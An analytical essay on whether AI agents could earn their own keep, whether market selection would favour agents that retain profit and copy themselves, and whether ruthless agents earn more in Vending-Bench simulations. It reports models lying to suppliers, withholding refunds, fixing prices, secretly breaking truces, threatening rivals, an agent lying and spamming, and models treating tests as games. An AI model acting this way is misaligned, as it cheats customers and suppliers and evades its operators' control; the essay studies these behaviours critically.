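
Newer models do better but still fall short of what an employer would want. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65 per cent of the available marks, though a client might pay nothing for a partly finished report. In a later test of six models, including the successors of those two, none met Epoch's standard for an employee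 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Running an agent costs little compared with human wages. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) estimates that using that model as an engineer costs under $6 an hour, and Qu and colleagues mention a cheaper model, MiniMax M2.5, at about $1 an hour. An agent running nonstop for 30 days would need about $4,300 at the higher rate and $720 at the lower. Few agents need to run all the time, and one that runs only when it has an order could need much less.

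### Finding customers

The Remote Labor Index does not test a large part of running a business, because its projects come with a brief and exclude direct contact with clients. In trials where agents have to find work themselves, most have sold almost nothing.

In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent named Saul ran an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. It had a computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account and a card with $100 on it. Saul made some sensible changes to the app's code, then spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It also lied and sent spam. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

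Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447. Saul's cash fell by only $99.50, less than a quarter of that. Most of the rest was presumably the bill for the 320.7 million tokens (pieces of text) that the model read. The trial isn't a fair test of whether an agent can break even, because a day is very short for finding customers and the agent was told to grow the business as much as possible, not to cover its costs.

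Running Unattended gives its agent, Tally, $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* explains that a person set up the accounts and owns the business. Tally works in scheduled sessions with only text files for memory. It began by selling a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. On its second day, it found another AI that was selling similar kits and still reported no revenue after about 200 days of operation.

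After two weeks Tally hadn't sold anything either. Running Unattended's *Week 2* (2026), written on 12 October, reports 61 visitors that week and two checkouts that people started but didn't pay for. By then Tally had switched to shader packs (collections of visual effects for video games) because buyers were already paying for similar products, including packs whose makers said they had used AI. Two earlier ideas had failed because they needed accounts that the owner never set up.

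The 60-day trial ran until 26 November, so these figures cover only its first quarter, and the new products had barely gone on sale. Tally also reports spending none of its $100, although it had run 52 sessions by then. Someone must have been paying for the model, and the break-even condition would have to include that bill.

One agent did eventually make a sale. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) reports revenue of $6.74 after 41 days and more than 200 runs. At Latent.Space's rate, that would pay for a little over an hour of GPT-6 Astra. These trials are small and self-reported, but operators looking for publicity would have more reason to exaggerate sales than to hide them.

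According to Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, Polsia, a product that starts and runs businesses automatically, was bringing in far more, $500,000 a month, three months after its founder, Ben Broca, built it. This is the platform's income, and nobody appears to have audited it. It suggests that people will pay to have an AI run a business for them, but doesn't show whether those businesses make money.

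### How near is self-funding?

Qu and colleagues describe self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility, but their examples of earnings are thin. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, but do not report its costs. They also cite the Remote Labor Index as a demonstration of agents doing freelance work, although its clients had already bought the work from people and no agent was paid. They concede that breaking even is still too hard for most agents.

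They reply that an agent only needs to profit in one narrow line of work, or in occasional good periods, and that falling model prices will bring more kinds of work within reach. The menu agent's accounts support this, since halving the price of model calls cut the share of jobs it had to get right from 80 per cent to 49 per cent. An agent that sits idle most of the time on a small server might need only a few regular customers. Some agent could plausibly be covering its costs this way already, without anyone having noticed or audited it.

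Keeping a profitable niche is harder than finding one, because anyone can rent the same language model and offer the same service. Qu and colleagues recognise that profitable opportunities fade, and say a fully independent agent would have to keep changing its methods. In the invented example, competition halved the price of a menu, which together with a few failed jobs cut the monthly surplus from $1,200 to $102. The agent could still keep running, but saving the $6,000 for a copy would take nearly five years instead of five months.

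## When markets would favour agents that keep and grow their money

Even an agent that needs five years to save for one copy builds up more money than agents that save nothing. If that difference lasted, the savers would end up with most of the money in their market, even if they were no better at the work and nobody preferred them. Economists have studied this kind of process since the 1950s, mainly to find out whether they can safely assume that companies maximise profit.

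### Profit without a plan

Whether a business survives depends on whether it makes a profit, whatever its owners intended. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, built a theory on this observation. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving would be on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. Survivors don't even have to be good at what they do, because they only have to outperform their competitors.

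The theory applies easily to AI agents because it assumes nothing about motives. The effect on a menu agent's balance would be the same whether it kept its earnings because of a line in its settings, a bug in its payout code or a disposition to accumulate money.

Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that companies maximise profit. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the research that followed, Blume and Easley (2007) point out that selection can only work on behaviour that already exists in the market, a limit Alchian had already seen. If no company maximises profit, the least bad of them will survive. Selection also stops working when somebody outside the market covers a business's losses, as Andon Labs did for Mona's café.

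Luck can also be mistaken for fitness. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Surviving a long time therefore doesn't prove skill unless one knows how many started. The same caution applies to the original Spore.fun agent, the only one of 14 still running in May 2025.

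### A worse earner that ends up richer

A simple model shows how much keeping money matters compared with earning it. Suppose an agent's money earns a return *r* each month, and the agent keeps a share *k* of that profit, its retention rate. Each month its wealth is multiplied by

1 + *k* · *r*

Two agents each start with $1,000. Agent A earns 5 per cent a month and keeps all of it. Agent B earns 6 per cent a month but pays half to its operator, so its wealth grows by 3 per cent a month.

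| Month | A's wealth | B's wealth | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% |
| 12 | $1,796 | $1,426 | 56% |
| 36 | $5,792 | $2,898 | 67% |
| 72 | $33,545 | $8,400 | 80% |

B gets more out of every dollar, but after three years A has about twice as much money. By then B has paid its operator about $1,900, and adding that back would bring B's total to only about $4,800.

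A grows faster than B whenever A's *k* · *r* is higher. To keep pace, B would have to retain five-sixths of its profit. In this model, doubling the retention rate helps as much as doubling the return. But an agent cannot keep more than all of its profit, so once most agents in a market do that, any differences in growth among them come from skill.

The weakest assumption is that every extra dollar earns the same return. Suppose each agent can use only $2,000 in the menu trade, and any further money earns nothing. After three years A has about $4,200 and B about $2,750, so A is still richer. But each has only $2,000 invested in the trade, from which B makes $120 a month and A makes $100. A's extra savings have brought it no extra customers, and would matter only if A used them to enter another trade, survive a bad spell or pay for a copy that could find customers elsewhere.

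### What economists have proved

The earliest formal models supported Friedman. Blume and Easley describe work by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson in which companies grow by reinvesting their earnings. If prices are fixed and every company has the same technology, those that maximise profit grow fastest and take over the market.

However, prices change as successful companies expand. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that when capital moves between companies, the resulting price changes also alter which company is most profitable. The process may never settle, and inefficient companies can drive out efficient ones. Menu agents would face the same problem. An agent that makes $1,200 a month and spends $6,000 on each copy could become 64 agents in two and a half years if every copy did equally well. Together they would sell 6,400 menus a month, but the price would probably have collapsed long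 before then.

In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, a company's owners decide how much profit to reinvest and how much to withdraw. A company run in the owners' best interests keeps only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses will exhaust. The companies most likely to survive follow a different rule. So an agent run purely for its operator's benefit would not last longest, even if the operator is perfectly sensible.

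To survive, an agent must also avoid bets that are good on average but ruinous in a bad run. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything gives the highest average return, 20 per cent a round, but the first loss wipes the agent out. If it stakes half its money each time, a typical run of six wins and four losses leaves it 29 per cent poorer. If it stakes a fifth, the same run leaves it 22 per cent richer. Staking a fifth follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected growth rate of wealth instead of expected winnings.

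Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, summarises Blume and Easley's 1992 finding that if all traders in a financial market save at the same rate, those who follow a rule like Kelly's eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows such a rule, the traders who predict best may not prosper most.

The condition about equal saving is essential, as an invented market shows. Each month, demand for menus is equally likely to rise or fall, and two agents bet on which will happen. Each agent receives a share of the pool in proportion to the size of its winning bet.

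- X saves 95 per cent of its wealth each month and correctly splits its savings evenly between the two outcomes.
- Y saves 98 per cent but overestimates the chance of a rise, so it puts 60 per cent of its savings on a rise and 40 per cent on a fall.

After a rise, Y's wealth relative to X's is multiplied by (0.98 × 0.60) ÷ (0.95 × 0.50), or about 1.24. After a fall, it is multiplied by about 0.83. One month of each raises Y's relative wealth by about 2 per cent, even though Y's beliefs are wrong, because X spends a slightly larger share of its wealth every month. If both saved the same share, Y's relative wealth would fall by 4 per cent over the same two months.

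The 1992 result covers such differences. A trader who saves at the highest rate in the market and also judges the odds correctly will eventually own everything. Some perfectly rational traders lose out because they prefer to spend more or invest more cautiously, so their wealth grows too slowly. Some later research assumes that every trader reinvests the same fraction, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about retention.

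According to the market selection hypothesis, markets favour rational traders with accurate beliefs and drive out the rest. The hypothesis holds under two main assumptions. Markets must be complete, which means that people can buy a claim on any possible future event. Traders must also be equally patient, which means they have the same discount factor, the weight given to next year's consumption compared with this year's. Sandroni proved that in one such economy every surviving trader has accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of complete markets, where survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitude to risk. In later work, Blume and Easley show that the conditions in these papers are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still disappear.

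The hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset push up its price. Rational traders then see little point in buying it and may reasonably choose to spend more now. Their lower saving eventually drives them out of the market, while the optimists survive.

AI agents trade in very incomplete markets. No menu agent can buy a contract that pays out if its host closes its account or its model provider doubles the price. These theorems therefore do not guarantee that the agents with the best judgement would win. They do not support B either, because in the example of incomplete markets, low saving again eliminates the better-informed traders.

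All of this describes who holds the wealth after a very long time, in economies where everyone's property is secure. An agent's property is not secure if its operator can empty its account.

### Wealth can concentrate without the trait spreading

A's growing fortune does not mean that there are more agents like A. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, discusses a formula that helps to separate the two, the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes in a population. It was published in 1970 by George Price but makes no reference to genes or biology:

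Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* · Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of successors an individual leaves (counting itself if it survives), and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures selection, meaning whether individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures inheritance, or how far successors differ from the individuals they came from.

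The result depends on whether one counts dollars or agents. If each dollar is an individual, then in 36 months each of A's dollars leaves 5.79 successors and each of B's leaves 2.90. The share of money held by A, which keeps everything, rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Inheritance is perfect, since a dollar that A keeps still belongs to A. But if each agent is an individual, the population remains one A and one B.

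The trait spreads only if money buys more agents with the same disposition. Suppose 50 of 100 menu agents keep their profit and 50 pay it out, and each keeper uses its savings to buy one copy of itself. If the copies also keep their profit, there are now 100 keepers among 150 agents, and the keepers' share has again risen from 50 to 67 per cent.

Now suppose that each of the 50 copies the keepers paid for runs on whichever language model is cheapest that month, and as a result only half the copies are keepers. Then 75 of the 150 agents are keepers, which is half, as before. The selection term still adds 17 percentage points, but the inheritance term subtracts 17.

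This is close to the present situation, because a few laboratories make the models that most agents use. A disposition that comes from the model is much the same in every agent that runs on it, which leaves selection little to act on. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the speed of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. Agents on the same model do differ in their prompts and scaffolds, and a rule written there, such as "keep 90 per cent of profit for expansion", would pass unchanged from copy to copy. Attitudes may pass on less reliably, as they did with Spore.fun's Adam and Eve.

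Earnings could also favour one model over another. If agents running on one model made more money than others, more people would choose that model, and its developer would receive more in fees. The developer could still remove a disposition from all of those agents at once by retraining the model.

Even with perfect inheritance, selection would favour agents that gained money and spent it on successors, keeping a reserve for bad months, over agents that only hoarded it, because idle money doesn't pay for copies. Some of the agents that spread would therefore have quite small balances. Hendrycks argues similarly in an appendix that an agent that tries to keep all its power and resources for itself may not survive, and could do better by giving some of them up to create other agents.

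### Who reinvests the money

The model of A and B leaves out who decides what to do with the profit, and this affects which agent does better. An agent can reinvest its own earnings, its operator can reinvest them, or other people can copy an agent they have seen succeed.

If the agents decide for themselves, A wins, as the table shows. It accumulates money faster than B and can pay for more copies.

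Now suppose that Ines owns both agents and all their money. She would move the money to B, which earns more, and tell it to stop paying out until the business had grown. At 6 per cent a month, $1,000 would become $8,147 in three years, well above A's $5,792. If she needed an income instead, she would still choose B. A's habit of keeping everything gives it no advantage, because Ines can decide how much either agent keeps. She would choose an agent for its skill at earning, along with honesty or anything else she cares about.

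Outside investors would also tend to prefer B. According to Blume and Easley, if markets were complete and investors had accurate expectations, they would not fund companies that failed to maximise profit, and such companies would never start. Investors with mistaken expectations might fund almost anything, as the buyers of ai16z's token showed, and an agent that can raise money from such investors doesn't need to save.

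People can copy a successful agent without receiving any money from it. Even if B paid out every cent, its prompt could still spread to a thousand other operators. Alchian saw imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. He thought that people who can't tell which action will be best copy whatever successful businesses have in common. Someone who copies an agent's whole scaffold because it made money may therefore also copy a rule that has nothing to do with its success, including one that makes it hold on to funds. Imitators also make mistakes, and Alchian noted that an imperfect copy sometimes does better than the original.

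A person has to decide to create another agent unless the existing agent reinvests its money. Even then, customers choose what to buy, and hosts and payment companies can refuse service. Qu and colleagues' level 3 requires new copies to be started faster than copies are shut down, which they write as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown), where λ is a rate. If the menu agent can start a copy every five months, the number of agents grows only if each lasts longer than that on average. If every month were like its leaner ones, each agent would have to last nearly five years.

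### Would competition leave people any choice?

Hendrycks would expect little protection from having people make the decisions. His argument starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. (Hendrycks calls the resemblance "retention", which here doesn't mean keeping profit.) AI agents are likely to meet all three, since companies adapt them for different purposes, build new versions on old ones and copy the ones that work.

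In its strongest form, the argument is that competition limits the choices of the people who select agents. Even a company that picks its agents carefully has to keep up with its competitors. If it rejects an agent that is effective but hard to control, a less careful company will use that agent and take its customers. Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection, by people, from natural selection, because competition largely decides what people select. He also expects people to stop checking an agent after months without a problem, since checking costs money. By the same reasoning, an operator who approves every payment would have slower and more expensive agents than one who lets them spend freely. Markets could therefore favour acquisitive agents even if no operator wanted them, because each operator would be trying not to fall behind.

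The three conditions don't establish much by themselves, because so many things meet them. Hendrycks' examples include languages, musical genres and car designs. He accepts that the strength of selection is an open question, but its direction is just as uncertain. His conclusion is also easier to reach than it may seem, because his definition of selfishness includes an AI that takes over a person's job without knowing what a person is. A market could produce many agents that are selfish in that sense but still forward every cent to their operators.

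Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Mutations in nature arise without regard to what would be useful, whereas AI developers make changes deliberately, test them and discard the ones they dislike. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares this with how people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. He thinks people would select for helpfulness and against aggression even in a highly competitive AI race.

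Hendrycks anticipates this reply and warns that selecting against selfish behaviour may fail when an agent is aware of its situation and can adjust its behaviour accordingly. The selection may also come too late, once people depend on the agents. And an agent selected to be unselfish may lose out to others that were not.

The comparison with dogs seems the better guide to the narrower question of who keeps the profit. Competition pushes operators to favour traits that benefit them and harm others. But an agent that keeps its profit does so at the operator's expense, and operators have every reason to notice. They might leave an agent with a larger reserve if that helped it grow, but they would expect to get the money back eventually.

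The comparison fails when an agent buys its own copies, because then it has no breeder. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a "proven mechanism" for producing selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in computers as in living things. He takes it more seriously than the argument that agents would acquire resources as a means to other goals, which he says rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether people will allow unsupervised selection, and less about what it would do.

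Speed is another weak point in Hendrycks' case. He expects AI generations to pass in minutes, with millions or billions in a human lifetime. An agent that has to buy its copies can multiply only as fast as it earns, though his estimate may hold for programs that copy themselves freely. At one copy every five months, a line of menu agents would go through about seven generations in three years. The models they run on would change much faster. Mona's café used at least three models in its first seven months. The developer would replace a model when selection on its disposition had hardly begun. An agent that ran its own copy of an openly available model could keep the same model, but it would fall behind competitors that switched to better ones.

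### Simulated markets

Researchers have begun to test parts of the argument with language models in artificial economies. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents move around a grid and gather resources to stay alive. The researchers made it possible for the agents to reproduce but did not tell them to. The agents reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps with very few deaths.

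The study suggests that this reveals "intrinsic reproductive drives". A simpler explanation is that a model given a short list of actions in a game tends to try them, particularly when the game resembles others in its training text. Food was also plentiful and the researchers had disabled attacks and sharing, so the trial shows little about which agents would survive when resources are scarce.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) comes closer to a test of market selection. Its agents answer arithmetic problems in a simple market, and a new agent replaces each one that goes bankrupt. The researchers also ran a neutral version without incentives, in which agents still vary and pass on their traits, but those traits don't affect how fast they spread. Any consistent change in the neutral version must therefore come from how agents are copied. This isolates the inheritance term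 of the Price equation, and the difference between the two versions shows what selection adds.

This control matters because a language model that rewrites an agent's prompt may drift towards certain phrases or habits whether or not they earn money. Without the neutral version, researchers could mistake that drift for an effect of the market. According to the study, the results emerged from a collective process that is hard to understand by examining one agent at a time, which makes it harder to control agents through market incentives. However, solving sums is very different from running a business, and because a rule replaces bankrupt agents, the agents don't save up and buy copies themselves.

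Wealth plays a larger part in *Economy of Minds* (2026), in which agents with different roles pay one another while they work on a shared task. Agents that contribute to a successful result become richer, last longer and are more likely to be copied with slight changes to make new agents. In one run, the agent that carried out the steps of a task produced a long line of descendants and the agents that wrote final answers also multiplied, while the planner and the literature-search agent left few descendants.

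So money can determine which agents leave successors, at least when the simulation's rules link the two. But the rewards came from solving the task, and agents became rich by being useful to the group. A direct test of retention would put agents like A and B in the same market, with different payout rules, and charge them for their copies. It could then replace the underlying model halfway through and check whether the agents still kept their money.

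## Whether ruthless agents earn more

In the growth formula 1 + *k* · *r*, an agent that keeps more of its profit has a higher *k*. A ruthless agent, meaning one willing to deceive, cheat or collude to earn more, might instead have a higher *r*, the return on its money. It could lie to suppliers, refuse refunds or fix prices. If so, a market would favour ruthless agents even if they paid out as much of their profit as honest ones. Ruthlessness is different from acquisitiveness, since the menu agent could cheat restaurants and still forward its whole balance to Ines on Friday.

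The agents in real shops were too lenient to show whether ruthless agents earn more. Andon Labs also tests agents in simulated businesses, where some newer models have been much less lenient.

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has an agent run a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, haggles with them, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Its score is its year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. This version of the test added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site.

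Andon Labs tells the agent to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year, so a large balance is not evidence that the agent is acquisitive. The test also doesn't measure retention, because no operator withdraws any profit, so every agent keeps all of it.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. An agent could report a rival to the management, which always sent the same automatic reply and never intervened.

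An agent in the solo test can lie to suppliers and refuse refunds, but it can't fix prices or break a truce because it has no rivals. Press coverage has sometimes mixed up the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) lists broken agreements among the ways Opus 5 reached its record balance of $11,182, but that balance comes from the solo test.

### Balances and conduct

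In the table below, the Opus and Fable models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Grok from xAI.

| Model | Average solo balance | Arena results | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | No firm figure | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lost to GPT-5.5, beat Opus 4.8 | Paid no refunds, invented suppliers' quotes, fixed prices |
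| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Beat Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Paid refunds, quoted real prices, joined some cartels |
| Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, beat Fable 5 | Fixed prices less often, no deception found |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Last of three | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Second of three, about $7,000 | Broke 11 agreements, invented quotes, paid almost no refunds |
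| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | First of three, about $7,400 | Broke 2 agreements, paid refunds |
| Kimi K3 | No figure | Last of three, about $3,200 | Broke 1 agreement |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | No figure | No report |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No figure | No report |

Most of the solo balances come from Andon Labs' leaderboard as of late September 2026. The Opus 4.6 balance comes from Inc., and the GPT-5.5 balance comes from Doroshenko, who collects benchmark scores in a newsletter. The July Arena balances come from TechFeed.

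Small gaps on the leaderboard mean little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs reports a margin of error of more than $1,000 for each model's average. GPT-6 Astra's lead of over $4,300 is much less likely to be due to luck.

Some of the conduct that made headlines was ordinary business. Gay Pages' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 raised its Kit Kat price by 75 per cent when a rival's machine ran short. Shops often charge more for scarce goods, though Claudius rarely did. Opus 4.6 also did things that would be wrong in a real business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

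GPT-5.5 had a better record. Andon Labs found that it quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, but that it also took part in price cartels. In a later set of Arena runs, it turned down every invitation to collude.

### What the refunds were worth

The July Arena round is the best basis for estimating what an agent gains by refusing refunds. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 over six runs, or $1.42 a run, while Sol paid $655, or about $109 a run. If both received about the same number of valid complaints, refusing them saved Opus 5 roughly $108 a run, or 1.5 per cent of its final balance. Sol still won, finishing about $400 ahead.

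Opus 4.6 valued the tactic more highly. According to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes at the end of its simulated year and credited it with saving "hundreds of dollars". That is Opus's own unaudited estimate, and it may have been entitled to reject some of the complaints. But even a saving of $900 would explain only about a third of its $2,539 lead over Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the solo test.

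A few hundred dollars could decide the ranking of closely matched agents. Opus 4.6 finished $493 ahead of GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 was as generous with refunds when it worked alone, those refunds might account for most of the gap.

### Lies to suppliers

Lying to suppliers could be worth more, because the cost of stock affects every sale. Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut from one supplier, according to Claude World, by saying it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had also bought from others, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

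Suppose an agent sells 400 cans a month at $2 and pays $1 for each, which leaves $400 a month before other costs. A 40 per cent discount on what it pays raises that to $560. Over a year the agent would gain $1,920, far more than Opus 5 saved on refunds. On a single order of 400 cans, it would gain only $160.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.7 also invented competing quotes, so lying may explain some of the difference. This is the most plausible case of profitable misconduct in the tests, but it doesn't show that an agent has to lie to get a good price. GPT-5.5 bargained with real quotes and still beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

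The simulation probably also makes lying too easy. A real wholesaler could check a claim of customer loyalty like Opus 4.6's against its sales records.

### What a cartel is worth

In one Arena run, Opus 4.8 agreed with its rivals to coordinate prices and raised those of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. Whether such a rise pays depends on how many sales it costs. If a can costs the agent $1 and sells for $2, the new price is $2.68 and the profit per can goes from $1 to $1.68. The agent comes out ahead unless its sales fall by more than about 40 per cent. In general, the largest fall it can afford is

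*d* ÷ (*m* + *d*)

where *m* is the profit per item before the rise and *d* is the amount of the rise.

A cartel member can earn more for a while by cheating the others. In the July round, Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14, according to TechFeed. A one-cent difference matters because Arena customers almost always buy the cheapest option.

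Suppose the location sells 30 of these drinks a day. If three agents share the sales at $2.15, each earns $6.50 a day. An agent that charges $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20, while the others sell none. If they retaliate the next day and the price settles at $1.55, each agent earns 50 cents a day.

| Days since the first price cut | Total for the cheat | Total for each agent if nobody had cheated |
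|---|---|---|
| 1 | $19.20 | $6.50 |
| 3 | $20.20 | $19.50 |
| 4 | $20.70 | $26.00 |
| 30 | $33.70 | $195.00 |

So cheating pays only if the agreement was about to collapse anyway or if the others are slow to notice. Opus 5 tried to keep its rivals from noticing. It offered them a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting them on its most profitable products. After it abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3, it said nothing for a week, while both it and Sol undercut Kimi K3. That may have cost Kimi K3 a good deal, but Opus 5 didn't necessarily gain, because Sol was taking customers too.

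In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 proposed every price-fixing agreement and finished last, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

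Part of the gap arises because Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high. Comparing Fable 5's balances in its nine runs with a cartel and its three without would give a more direct estimate of how much the cartels were worth, although three runs are very few.

Savings can also help an agent enforce a cartel. Opus 4.8 warned a rival that it and another agent had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would be the first to go bankrupt in a price war. Suppose a price war costs each agent $50 a day. An agent with $6,000 could last 120 days, and one with $1,000 could last 20. An agent that sent its whole balance to its operator every Friday couldn't make that threat unless the operator agreed to cover its losses. Agents that keep their profit would therefore have an advantage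 besides being able to buy copies. However, Opus 4.8 made its threat in a simulation, and the threat doesn't show that a price war would have been profitable.

### Ruthless or just better at business

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs has said that the more ruthless models were more profitable. The solo balances fit this fairly well, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 behaved worse than GPT-5.5 and earned much more. But price-fixing and broken truces require other agents, so they cannot explain the solo balances. The remaining possible explanations are how the models handled refunds, their lies to suppliers, and their skill.

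The Arena results fit Petersson's view less well. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7, which lied to suppliers and paid no refunds, and Sol beat Opus 5. Sol was not entirely honest, as its one-cent undercut shows, but it broke far fewer agreements than Opus 5 and paid many more refunds. The Arena result that best supports Petersson's view is Opus 4.7's win over the better-behaved Opus 4.8.

Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 doesn't isolate the effect of honesty, even though they are successive models from the same developer, because Opus 4.8 was also worse at several unrelated things. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it charged far more for Coke than its competitors did and kept the price up after sales had stopped, treating this as "premium positioning".

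Opus 4.8 also ended with a much higher balance when Andon Labs reduced its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max", it produced about five times as much reasoning text, which filled its context window faster, so it had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. If so, forgetting explains part of the gap between the two models, and Opus 4.8 might have earned considerably more without behaving any worse.

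Petersson's pattern could also arise if trusting models tend to be honest. A model trained to be agreeable might both treat customers fairly and believe what suppliers tell it. It would then lose money to fraud, and more suspicious models would seem to profit from their own dishonesty. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business, and quotes Andon Labs as saying the model trusted its suppliers too much. According to a post listed on Backlist, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.8 attributes the model's lower score partly to weakness against hostile agents. GPT-5.5's success suggests that a model can deal honestly without being so easy to cheat.

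These tests therefore don't establish that misconduct caused the higher profits. Refusing refunds had little effect on profits in the one round with figures for two models, and lying to suppliers may have had a larger effect. A better test would run the same model many times with and without a rule against lying to suppliers. The model's skill would be the same in both sets of runs, so the difference in average profit would show how much lying added.

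For now, agents could earn far more by managing better than by cheating. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance, though the estimate doesn't come from people taking the test. Withholding another $100 in refunds would barely narrow the $47,000 gap between the two. But if agents become almost equally good at buying and stocking, a small gain from cheating could decide which of them earns the most.

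### The instruction to do whatever it takes

In the prompt, Andon Labs demanded profit in very strong terms, so the agents may only have been following instructions. On this view, the test is like the board game Diplomacy, in which lying is part of play and players aren't considered dishonest for it.

The comparison is not quite right, because people who play Diplomacy have agreed to be lied to, whereas Andon Labs' prompt doesn't mention lying. The prompt's wording probably increased the misconduct, but how far an agent went also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, refused to collude, reasoning that "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains", and GPT-5.5 paid its refunds.

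Operators can write a different prompt, and TechRepublic recommends one that explicitly bans false claims, price coordination and refusing valid refunds. It cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested.

Whether operators would write such rules depends on who loses money from the misconduct. An agent that cheats suppliers takes money from strangers and passes it on to its operator, whereas one that keeps its profit leaves the operator with less. The operator may therefore choose not to investigate how the agent got a good price. This makes Hendrycks' argument that competition limits what operators can refuse stronger for ruthless agents than for agents that keep their profit. If Ines bans lying and her competitors don't, she may lose business to them.

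### Did the agents know it was a game?

Several of the models realised the business wasn't real. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement it could pass off as "market stabilization". Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge quoted by Futurism, says models used to seem confused about what they were but now have a good grasp of their situation.

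An agent that knows nobody will be hurt may behave worse than it would with real customers. According to TechFeed, Petersson replies that nobody has established whether models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people tell video games from real life. He is right, but this lack of evidence doesn't show that the models would cheat real customers.

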